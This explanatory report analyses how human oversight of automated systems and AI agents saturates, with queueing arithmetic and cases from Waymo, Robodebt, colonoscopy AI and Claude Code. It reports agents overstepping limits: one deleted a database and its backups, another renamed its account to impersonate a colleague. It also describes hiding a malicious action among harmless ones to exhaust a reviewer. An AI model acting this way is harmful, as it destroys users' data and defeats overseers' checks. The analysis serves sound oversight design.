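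At the March hearing, Waymo would not disclose its ratio of remote staff to vehicles, how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic, or when it would have more capacity to respond. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, said the company analyses demand and has "dynamic systems" for increasing the supply of assistants, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Those systems did not prevent the backlog in December. To judge whether they would be enough next time, the city would need to know how many assistants are normally on duty and how many more can start work within a few minutes.

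### How a precaution for a small fleet saturates a large one

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that they worked well in smaller outages. It has since begun adapting them to its current scale. A growing company might not notice the problem sooner.

Suppose a remote assistant needs one minute to answer a request, and each car normally makes two requests an hour. A company with 50 cars has four assistants on duty. When it grows to 1,000 cars, it has 40 assistants on duty. In a blackout, 30% of the cars are in the area without power, and each of those makes ten requests an hour.

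| | 50 cars | 1,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Cars per assistant | 12.5 | 25 |
| Average wait on a normal day | 3 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Requests an hour, normal day | 100 | 2,000 |
| Requests an hour, start of blackout | 220 | 4,400 |
| Requests that staff can answer an hour | 240 | 2,400 |

The larger company has half as many assistants per car, yet its normal waits are slightly shorter because a larger team needs proportionally less spare capacity. This efficiency gain depends on cars needing help at different times. When the blackout causes many cars to need help at once, the smaller company's staff can just keep up, while the larger company gets almost twice as many requests as its staff can answer.

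A waiting car makes no new requests, so the queue would eventually level off. If assistants answered requests in order, about 320 of the 1,000 cars would be stopped at any moment, each waiting about eight minutes. Real conditions would probably be worse, because stopped cars block others and tangled traffic takes longer to sort out.

The large fleet could avoid saturation by keeping the small fleet's ratio, which would take 80 assistants, twice as many as it needs on a normal day. Waymo has instead given its cars more information about power outages so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This reduces the number of requests, but it also removes a check. Removing it adds little risk if the assistants almost always told cars to go ahead, but more risk at each intersection if they regularly stopped cars from making dangerous moves.

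The original precaution was probably sensible for a few cars, because one car waiting at a junction for a few seconds is a minor nuisance. Hundreds of waiting cars can block an ambulance, so a company that expands an automated service has to reconsider what happens if every unit takes the same precaution at once.

### Comparing ways to hold a reserve

An organisation can keep people on call, train staff from other teams, put off less urgent work, or design the system to reach a safe state without human help. If the agency's referrals jumped to 60 an hour for four hours, they would arrive twice as fast as its three reviewers could check them.

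| Reserve | Result after four hours | Main cost | When it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 cases waiting | Long delays for claimants | In any large surge |
| Three people on call, ready in an hour | 30 waiting | Payment for being available | The same event keeps them from working |
| Three cross-trained colleagues, ready in ten minutes | 5 waiting | Practice time, and delays to their own work | Their own team is also overloaded |
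| Postponing the least urgent 60% | Urgent cases at the usual load, 144 postponed | Longer waits for the rest | Nobody can tell which cases are urgent |
| Software stops suspending payments | No new referrals | Fraudulent payments go out | Doing nothing is also dangerous |

These results are simple arithmetic and assume that the extra staff work as fast as the regular reviewers, which is unlikely if they rarely do the job. In a staffing method that HSE (2001) published for control rooms, good practice for operators who cover for others includes a minimum amount of control-room time each month. The method also favours regular exercises on major accident scenarios. The agency could have its three cross-trained colleagues review cases for half a day every month, including some from past surges. This would take 18 working days a year in total, much less staff time than employing three more full-time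 reviewers.

Organisations can also share on-call staff. If ten agencies each had a surge on one day in a hundred, independently, two or more would need the shared team at once on only about 0.4% of days. But if all ten bought their software from the same supplier, one faulty update could cause ten surges at once. An agency should therefore check what its reserve has in common with the system it backs up. Remote assistants who usually handle another city's cars could help in a local blackout, but they would be busy themselves if a software fault affected every city.

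Postponing work requires no extra staff and can take effect immediately, but only if someone has already decided what can wait. The agency might put suspensions that leave a claimant without rent money ahead of those that affect a small supplementary payment. Waymo told the city that, since the blackout, it has created a triage system for operational problems. How urgently a stopped car needs help depends on where it is as well as how long it has waited, because a car outside a fire station needs help before one on a quiet street.

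A safe state that needs no human is the only one of these reserves that doesn't depend on how many people are free. This is valuable because, according to HSE's *Control systems*, safety assessments typically assume that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may justify a claim of one in 100, but no better. An alarm flood removes one of the conditions for that lower figure, so a designer shouldn't assume it will hold during one.

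The fallback state has to be safe where the system will use it. Smith argues that pausing in an active lane, where a human driver would not, is not an adequate fallback, and wants the industry's technical standard to define a minimum acceptable fallback. Pulling over and parking would be much better, if the car can do it without asking for help and the kerb has room. In December, Waymo directed its cars to do this only after the backlog had formed. A car could instead start looking for a place to park once its request had gone unanswered for, say, 30 seconds. As the queue grew, more cars would then park instead of waiting in the road.

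## Recovering after a failure

The work a fault creates continues after the fault is fixed. Suppose the public agency loses its connection to the tax records for an hour, and 60 referrals arrive instead of the usual 24. The three reviewers check 30 of them, so about 30 claimants are still waiting for a decision when the connection returns. The same three reviewers have to clear that backlog. They also have to screen payments by hand if the agency keeps the software switched off while technicians look for the cause. If they upheld suspensions without the records they needed, they have to find those cases and reverse them.

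### How long a backlog takes to clear

Reviewers can work through a backlog only with their capacity margin:

time to clear = backlog ÷ capacity margin

If referrals return to 24 an hour, the team has spare capacity for six cases an hour and clears the 30-case backlog in about five hours. If they return to 28.5, it has spare capacity for only 1.5 an hour and takes four times as long, about 20 hours or two and a half working days.

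These are averages, and under the Erlang C assumptions the standard deviation is about three hours at the lower rate and 23 hours at the higher one, so the busier team could not give claimants a reliable date. It is also more exposed to a second fault. If the same fault recurred ten hours later, it would still have 15 cases left from the first one and would then need another 30 hours.

Moving people to the other two jobs can stop the recovery altogether:

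| Reviewers checking referrals | Time to clear at 24 an hour | Time to clear at 28.5 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Four, one of them borrowed | 1.9 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Three | 5 hours | 20 hours |
| Three, one of them half-time | 30 hours | Backlog grows |
| Two | Backlog grows | Backlog grows |

A manager will probably clear the backlog before rechecking closed cases, because the backlog is visible on the screen. A wrongly upheld suspension looks like a finished case, even though the claimant may have been without money for longer than anyone in the queue.

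### Why people may be unable to take over by hand

Suppose the agency's software screens 2,400 payments an hour. If a person needs two minutes to screen a payment, matching the software would take 80 people. The agency's three reviewers could screen 90 payments an hour, less than 4% of the total, and only if they ignored the backlog. The agency may once have had enough staff to screen every payment, but it has probably not kept them, and the number of payments may have grown since. A manual fallback plan therefore has to specify which payments to check, such as large ones to new bank accounts.

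People who know the old work also leave. If a fifth of them leave each year and their replacements learn only the automated version, about a third of the original group remain after five years. Mitchell and colleagues warn that organisations can end up with nobody who understands the work well enough to oversee it.

Those who stay may lose their skill, as Bainbridge predicted control-room operators would. Much of the recent debate about whether AI causes this loss is about one medical procedure.

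### What happened to colonoscopists who used AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors, with almost 28 years' experience on average, at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. After that, the doctors worked with the AI on some days and without it on others.

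The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change and the three months after it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

A change in working conditions is a more serious possibility. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The number rose mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from the waiting list. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that a heavier workload or fatigue could have lowered detection. Osmani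 also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose real skill in three months, though their habits might change.

Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But the study had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to distinguish hurried examinations from less skilled ones. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this omission important.

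Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, which was no better than before they had it. Loss of skill alone can't easily explain this result. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because their comparison groups included doctors whose unaided work had already got worse. But a change in patients or workload could also have lowered detection both with and without AI.

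Three of the study's authors described it as hypothesis-generating in their reply to letters about it. In one of those letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have moved their attention to other parts of the examination, and that this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong.

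### Later studies that found no loss of skill

The closest thing to a replication is a Norwegian trial reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, rather than counting adenomas.

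| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five points, so the trial does not rule out a moderate loss. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss.

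Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any effect may be temporary. That would only partly reassure an organisation facing an outage, because its staff would have to work unaided while still used to having help. The Norwegian doctors did an average of 117 examinations each after losing the AI, so a dip in the first few would barely show in their average results.

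A Japanese study is closer to the Polish arrangement because its 53 doctors worked both with and without AI over three years. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) found that their detection without AI did not decline. However, the study took place at one centre, and Pedersen and colleagues note that skills can change over three years for other reasons. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura writes that studies of the question differ too much in periods, populations and methods to support a definitive conclusion.

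One study found a fall in unaided performance, and two later ones did not. They give some reason to watch for a dip, but little reason to believe that experienced doctors permanently lose skill after a few months with AI. None of them tested what happens when people stop doing the work by hand for years, and the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI.

### Whether overseeing AI agents makes people worse at it

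Mitchell and colleagues think that people who oversee AI agents face a similar problem, and that the agents' design makes it worse. They focus on people who use an agent for their own work and are also responsible for checking it. These people need to know the task, follow the agent's plan and question its results. But handing work to the agent gives them fewer chances to look for evidence or solve problems themselves, so those abilities weaken. They then rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

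The last step in the argument, which Mitchell and colleagues sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer", is a feedback loop. Developers may treat users' approvals as a sign of success and train later systems on them. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which are easier to approve without thinking.

Experiments on automation bias support the claim that people accept wrong answers from AI. The evidence that using AI makes people less able to work without it is much weaker, because someone who accepts a wrong answer while using a tool has not necessarily lost any ability. To show a loss, researchers would have to test the same people unaided before and after months of using agents, and compare them with similar people who had not used any. Mitchell and colleagues review existing research and report no such experiment.

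Some of Mitchell and colleagues' evidence comes from developers' accounts of finding the work tedious or hard to concentrate on. Like the BCG survey, these accounts are weak evidence about errors. They also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. Zhou says the recordings were made during the writing task. Lower brain activity while a tool is helping doesn't show that people write worse without it. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential" and do not demonstrate it in a deployed system.

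They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as a plan unfolds. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt.

The strong version of the argument is therefore unproven. The risk is probably greatest for people who only read an agent's summary and click "approve", because they get much less practice than the payment reviewers. An organisation should test their unaided skills before relying on them.

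### Finding and reversing wrong decisions

Suppose the agency discovers that its tax records were wrong for two weeks. At 24 referrals an hour, reviewers decided 1,920 cases in that time. If they have spare capacity to recheck six cases an hour, they would need 320 hours, or eight weeks. A team that received 28.5 referrals an hour would have 2,280 cases to recheck and would need 38 weeks.

Alternatively, the agency could lift all the suspensions from those two weeks at once and recheck the cases afterwards. Some fraudulent payments would go out, but nobody would wait weeks for money because of the agency's mistake. Reversing decisions in bulk makes most sense when the same fault affected all of them and the harm to each person is serious.

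Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how large the task of recovery can become. The scheme looked for people who had been overpaid welfare. According to Information Age, the scheme divided a person's annual income by 26 and raised a debt if the result did not match the income they had reported for each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaging would assign them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so they would appear to have hidden income the whole time they were unemployed.

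The government had used algorithms to look for overpayments before Robodebt. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* identifies the lack of human oversight as the difference. By the end of 2016, the scheme had grown from a limited release to more than 20,000 debt notices a week, according to the Law Society Journal. If checking each person's payslips had taken half an hour, keeping up with that many notices would have required 250 full-time staff.

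Information Age puts the number of people who received debt notices at 526,000. SBS News reports that the scheme recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people between 2015 and 2019. Repairing the damage has taken longer than the scheme itself ran:

- In November 2020, a year after the first class action began, the government agreed to repay A$751 million and provide A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation.
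- In October 2022, it dropped investigations into almost 200,000 people. About 73,000 of them had never known they were under investigation, The New Daily (2023) reports.
- In June 2026, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. SBS News puts the number of registered claimants at about 125,000, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each.
- The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* gives the end of 2026 as the expected deadline for starting those payments, seven years after the scheme ended.

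Recovery could not properly begin until people with authority accepted that the decisions were wrong, so a shortage of staff does not explain most of this delay. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued despite several inquiries and numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging. A Royal Commission later uncovered new evidence that led to the second settlement, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

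Human checks alone would not have been enough either, because staff who applied the same averaging rule would have raised the same false debts, but more slowly. Staff would also have needed payslips or other independent evidence, and permission to drop a debt when that evidence contradicted the average.

An organisation can't rely on complaints to find its mistakes. The 73,000 people who never heard about their investigations couldn't have complained about them, and some people who do know about a decision will assume that the organisation is right.

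### What to prepare before a failure

How much reviewers must recheck after a failure depends on what the agency logged. For each decision, the agency should record which data and software version produced it, what the reviewer saw and what they decided. If the logs showed which 96 of the 1,920 cases relied on a wrong tax record, the reviewers could recheck those in two days instead of spending eight weeks on all of them. The automated system should not be able to alter or delete its own logs.

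The same applies to whatever the organisation needs to undo the system's actions. PocketOS's coding agent deleted the backups along with the database, so backups should be kept where the system can't delete them. People also need to know which earlier state was safe. Knight Capital spread its fault by removing software that had been working properly. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work for agents whose actions are irreversible. The organisation then needs another remedy. The agency can't undo a missed rent payment, but it could have emergency money ready for claimants who face eviction.

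A written manual procedure is of little use if nobody has practised it. Van de Sande and colleagues propose regular periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well people perform with and without it. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that people regularly do the underlying task unaided. These precautions are sensible, but their benefit is uncertain. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there was no established solution to deskilling.

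Practice also uses capacity. If one of the agency's reviewers spends four hours screening payments by hand, the other two fall 16 cases behind at 24 referrals an hour, and the full team catches up in less than three hours. At 28.5 referrals an hour, the two fall 34 cases behind, and the full team needs almost 23 hours to catch up. A team that busy will be tempted to cancel its practice, which would leave it less prepared for a failure even though it would take longer to recover from one.

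Finally, the organisation has to decide who may restart the system. Many people should be able to stop it, because an unnecessary stop usually only wastes time, except where stopping is itself dangerous. Fewer should be able to restart it, because restarting too early can repeat the original harm, and they should not be the people under most pressure to restore output. They need evidence that the fault is gone and that the reviewers can handle the work that follows. If the software has been off for a working day and then screens everything it missed, it will send 192 extra referrals at once. The team has time for only six extra referrals an hour, so clearing them would take 32 hours. Whoever approves the restart should therefore also be able to release the missed work in batches, much as Waymo returned its cars to their depots in waves after the blackout.

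## Restoring the margin by slowing, sorting or automating checks

Releasing missed work in batches after a restart keeps the system from creating work faster than people can handle it. An organisation can also limit the pace of work during normal operation. It can also send people fewer cases, ask them to approve plans instead of single steps, make actions easier to undo, have software do some of the checking, or hire more staff. These options relieve different shortages, so an organisation that picks the wrong one can spend a lot without improving its oversight.

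### Pausing a market and holding aircraft on the ground

US stock exchanges stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%, except late in the day. At 20% they close until the next day. These "circuit breakers", introduced after the 1987 crash, tripped four times in March 2020. A pause gives people time to find out what is happening and cancel orders they no longer want, but it doesn't reduce their workload.

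A known threshold can also make people hurry to act before the pause. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On the rule's fourth day, the market closed within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule. Many analysts thought investors had rushed to sell while they still could.

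Air traffic managers limit traffic before it exceeds what an airport can handle. If fog cuts the number of aircraft an airport can land from 60 an hour to 40, the FAA gives flights heading there later departure times. The aircraft wait safely at the gate, and controllers have fewer to watch in the air. Passengers arrive late, and if the fog lifts early, some landing slots go unused because the aircraft that could have filled them have not yet taken off.

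The public agency could use either method. Its software normally screens 2,400 payments an hour and suspends 24. If a fault raised suspensions to 60 an hour, the agency could keep referrals at 24 by slowing the software to 960 payments an hour, but 1,440 payments would then be late every hour, almost all of them legitimate. A circuit breaker that switched off suspensions after more than 40 in a clock hour would do less damage. It would trip about 41 minutes into the fault, with the reviewers some 20 cases behind. On normal days it would trip by chance about once every 1,000 hours. The agency would have to accept that some fraudulent payments would go out while suspensions were off.

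### Why arXiv's limit per person did not limit the total

arXiv is a website where researchers post papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them, and volunteer moderators screen what comes in. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and that these generated almost 9,000 support tickets. AI tools had made papers much quicker to produce. From 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month.

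Submissions still rose in October, to a record 42,152, 4.4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Doubling in two years requires growth of about 3% a month, so these figures show no sign of slower growth.

arXiv limited how many papers each person can submit, but the total also depends on how many people submit. Suppose 30,000 people submit one paper a month and 1,000 submit ten, for a total of 40,000. A limit of two would remove 8,000 papers, but 8,000 new people submitting one each would restore the total. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies to whoever submits a paper, not to all its authors, so five co-authors could still submit ten papers a month by sharing out the submissions.

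One month's figures aren't enough to tell what would have happened without the limit, and the total may not be the best measure of its success. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said a fairly small share of authors were taking up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time with poor papers, and that this could delay other people's papers by days or weeks (Gault, 2026). The limit could have eased that problem even while the total rose. To find out, arXiv would have to compare moderators' hours and authors' waiting times before and after the change.

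Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's submission limit ties the pace of science to the time moderators have, rather than to how much science people are doing. Rejected papers also count towards the limit. The limit is a real burden for someone with three good papers in one month, though arXiv describes it as a stopgap while the site improves its moderation tools.

### A cap on review hours

Limiting the number of submissions also doesn't limit their length. Someone who may submit only two has a reason to put more into each, and AI makes that easy. Naito proposes a scheme called Flow-by-Flow, which caps reviewers' working hours. It is meant for places like patent offices and journals, where anyone can submit and mistakes can do serious harm.

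The institution first sets a cap, such as 100 hours of review a week, below the workload at which its records show errors starting to rise. Software then scores each submission by counting things such as pages, claims and references, without judging quality. Ordinary submissions go straight into the queue. People who send unusually long submissions, or more than their allowance, must first spend some of their own time and pass an identity check to prove they did so themselves. Naito rejects a fee because wealthy submitters could simply pay it.

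In the paper's example, this means waiting at an office for two hours multiplied by the ratio of the score to a threshold. A submission that scores eight times the threshold would require a 16-hour wait. Naito does not recommend adopting this, because it would be hardest on disabled people and those who live far away, and offers it only as proof that some mechanism could meet the scheme's requirements.

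The cap protects reviewers even if the score is wrong, since a submission that takes longer than expected uses up more of the 100 hours. But the cap does not keep the queue short. If 130 hours of work arrived every week, the backlog would grow by 30 hours a week, and the institution would have to introduce quotas, hold a lottery or let people wait. Naito argues that an institution should make this choice openly instead of leaving reviewers to rush.

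Nobody has tried the scheme. In Naito's simulation, it delayed overload longer than hiring and training alone in 91% of runs, by a median of three years. But Naito had to assume how fast submissions would grow and how well the score would work. If people learned to get around the score within about six years, the scheme lost its advantage in most runs, and Naito thinks they might do so in one or two. The limit on submissions and the cap on hours would then be the only parts that still helped much.

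### Choosing which cases people see

Sending reviewers fewer cases can make a system safer if each case makes them worse at judging the next. *Oversight Has a Capacity*, published in June 2026, explores this with a simulated reviewer and 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting files. Software gives each action a risk score and refers those above a threshold to the reviewer. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of referrals. After that, each referral lowers the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer who starts to tire after 25 referrals has a 60% chance of catching a dangerous action on the 45th referral.

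| Referrals before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if everything is referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the software refers too little, it lets dangerous actions through itself. If it refers too much, the tired reviewer does.

This result comes from a model rather than a study of people and, as the paper acknowledges, it depends on the assumption that the reviewer gets steadily worse. Real reviewers can take breaks, and the English mammogram specialists showed no drop in cancer detection over as many as 200 cases. Before cutting referrals for this reason, the agency should find out whether its own reviewers miss more when they have more to check.

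The simulation also suggests that an attacker could get past oversight by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the software referred 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. When it referred 26%, the attacker needed about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer began to tire.

Sorting works only if there is a way to tell which cases are likely to be wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agents on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent stated its confidence in its answer, and a rule marked the least confident answers for human review. Two agents that performed almost equally well without review needed quite different amounts of it to reach 76% reliability.

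| Agent | Correct without review | Cases needing review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% |

Sonnet 5's confidence was evidently a better guide to which of its answers were wrong, and it would save people 96 reviews per 1,000 cases. The rule aimed for 81% on practice cases to leave a safety margin. At that target, people choosing cases at random would have had to review nearly half of them for either agent.

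No clinician reviewed the marked cases. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, and more review would be needed if hurried reviewers did worse. The 76% target would also leave almost a quarter of the answers wrong, so the study is more useful for comparing agents than for deciding how much review is enough.

An agent's confidence, or another AI system's rating of its work, is risky to trust without checking. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, studied a system that answers questions about financial reports while a second AI system scores the answers. Releasing consistently high-scoring answers without human review either broke a 5% limit on errors or spared people at most 1.3% of the tasks. Cho and Sun instead had experts judge a sample of answers, and used the results to set the passing score and the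 number of attempts the AI was allowed. As the experts judged more answers, the share that could safely skip review rose from 2.5% to 24.2%, with errors at about 1.2%.

This evidence takes expert time to collect. To be 95% confident that a single rule produces fewer than 5% errors, experts would have to judge 59 answers without finding a mistake, and testing several rules would require more answers. But if a quarter of the agency's referrals could skip review, the average wait would fall from 6.5 minutes to less than two. The guarantee holds only while both AI systems and the mix of tasks stay the same, so the experts would have to start again after a major update.

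Better sorting may also make the job more bearable. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about other approaches, such as concentrating on borderline cases. How people feel about a method may affect how long they keep trying, but it does not show how many errors they would catch with it.

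### Approving plans instead of single steps

If an agent's plan has 16 steps, a reviewer can answer 16 approval prompts or read the plan once. The plan also shows what the steps are for, which is often unclear from a single command.

Reviewing early makes sense if errors start early, and some evidence suggests they do. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of systems made up of several AI agents. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through a run and became visible much later. But only 37 of the faults arose while the agents were setting up the task or deciding what to do, so requiring approval of the initial plan could have caught at most about four in ten. Another 34 arose while the agents were carrying out a step. An AI model classified the faults. Because the study left out successful runs, it can't show how often a plan that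 looks sound goes wrong.

An agent may also depart from its plan, so plan approval needs software that restricts the agent to what the reviewer approved and requires new approval for anything else. Steps that could do irreversible harm, such as deleting records, should still get their own approval.

### Making actions easier to undo

Reversible actions give people more time. If the bank held the agency's payment files for an hour instead of a minute, a supervisor who typically needs 30 seconds would almost always be fast enough, but claimants would get their money about an hour later. Somebody would still have to notice the fault within that hour.

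Restoring an earlier copy of the system is often not enough. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failures. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

In one reported case, an agent was supposed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. Instead, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not have undone the name change.

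A restored agent can also repeat a payment it has already made. Ordinary software avoids this by giving each request a reference number, so that the bank can recognise a duplicate. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent may word the request differently the second time, so a number based on the original wording won't match. The agency could instead base the number on the claimant and the payment date, which stay the same.

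### Comparing automated checks with manual approval

Automated checks work quickly and don't get tired. Anthropic compared real Claude Code sessions that used manual approval with ones that used an automated check, looking only at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm meant something at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check.

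These percentages cover only the sessions that Anthropic's systems flagged, so they don't show how common serious harm was in either group. Suppose each group had 100,000 sessions, and the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 automated ones. Serious harm would then have occurred in 63 flagged manual sessions and 72 flagged automated ones, even though the automated group had a much lower percentage. Anthropic does not report how many sessions were in each group or how many it flagged.

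The automated check was optional at the time, so the people who chose it may have been more experienced or doing safer work than those who did not. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Even under "manual approval", some commands could run without a person looking at them, because almost half of active command-line users had set up rules that allowed this, and many of those rules were very broad.

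Some differences could make the automated check look worse than it is. For example, the check lets agents work longer without interruption, so each session may contain more chances to do harm. The comparison is consistent with the check being safer, but a fair test would randomly assign users to one method or the other and count serious harm across all their sessions.

### Objections to automated checks

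A check that resembles the agent it monitors may miss the same things the agent does. Two checks that each miss 10% of dangerous actions would together miss only 1% if their mistakes were independent. If half of each check's misses were actions that look harmless to both, they would miss more than 5%. Adding a person doesn't necessarily solve this, since Anthropic's testers were especially bad at catching the commands that its check had allowed.

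The best reply is to give the check different information. In 72% of the failures that Wang and colleagues studied, the agents had received or produced evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. An independent check that looked for such evidence could have caught many of these errors. The agency could, for example, look up a claimant's address in a second database instead of asking another AI model whether the suspension seems reasonable.

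Automated checks also make mistakes that people have to deal with. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, so people get prompts from the sessions where the agent is having the most trouble. Improving a check can introduce new errors. When Anthropic strengthened its check after tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

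Naito objects more broadly that if a person is accountable for the result, somebody still has to verify the check. Experts can do this without repeating every check by estimating the check's error rate from a sample, as Cho and Sun's method does. But Naito is right that a lower error rate doesn't guarantee less harm. If AI tripled the number of applications to a regulator and better screening halved the error rate, the number of harmful approvals would rise by half.

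People may also stop understanding work that they rarely do. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models this by assuming that people learn when they work on a case where the AI fails, and lose skill on cases they leave to the AI. To keep their skill level, they must work on at least this share of cases:

share = rate of forgetting ÷ (rate of learning × AI's failure rate + rate of forgetting)

If the two rates are equal, people must work on 91% of cases when the AI fails one time in ten and 99% when it fails one time in a hundred, so a smaller share of cases can be automated when the AI fails less often.

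Organisations should not set their practice time by this formula, because it assumes that people learn nothing from cases the AI gets right. If people do learn something from them, the required share would be lower, although according to the paper the effect persists as long as those cases teach less than failures do. The colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on whether skill fades at all, so they can't be used to estimate a rate of forgetting. Practice without AI should include easy cases, so that people know what normal work looks like.

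Software can also help people check without deciding for them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that verifying an agent's work must be "cheaper than uncritical acceptance". A tool that showed the tax record and the claimant's latest letter side by side would make it easier for a reviewer to disagree with a suspension. The paper cautions that almost all the research it draws on predates agents that work alone for long periods.

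### Hiring more reviewers

More staff can shorten queues and give each reviewer more time per case, but they are expensive, take time to train and may be hard to find. They also can't help a supervisor who has 60 seconds to stop a payment file, unless they take over work that is distracting the supervisor.

When demand keeps growing, each new reviewer puts off saturation by less than the one before. If capacity stays fixed, Naito's analysis gives:

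years until saturation = ln(capacity ÷ demand) ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth)

If the agency's 24 referrals an hour grew by 30% a year, its three reviewers would reach saturation in about ten months. A fourth reviewer would delay that by 13 months, a fifth by another ten and a tenth by only five.

Naito concludes that slowing the growth of demand matters more than hiring in the long run. For a team already close to saturation, though, hiring may be the better first step. Halving the growth rate to 15% would give the agency's three reviewers 19 months before saturation, while adding a fourth reviewer would give the team 23 months even at the original rate.

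### Matching the option to the shortage

| Option | Shortage it relieves | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Time | Stopping is itself dangerous |
| Limit on the system's rate | Staff and surge reserve | The delayed work is urgent |
| Cap on review hours | Attention | Nobody controls how much work joins the queue |
| Fewer, better-chosen referrals | Attention and staff | The errors are in cases nobody refers |
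| Plan approval | Attention | The fault arises while the agent carries out the plan |
| Reversible actions | Time | Nobody notices before the chance to undo has passed |
| Automated checks | Time, attention and staff | The check and the agent miss the same errors |
| More staff | Staff, and surge reserve if they have time to spare | The deadline is too short for anyone |

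## Testing oversight and watching the margin over time

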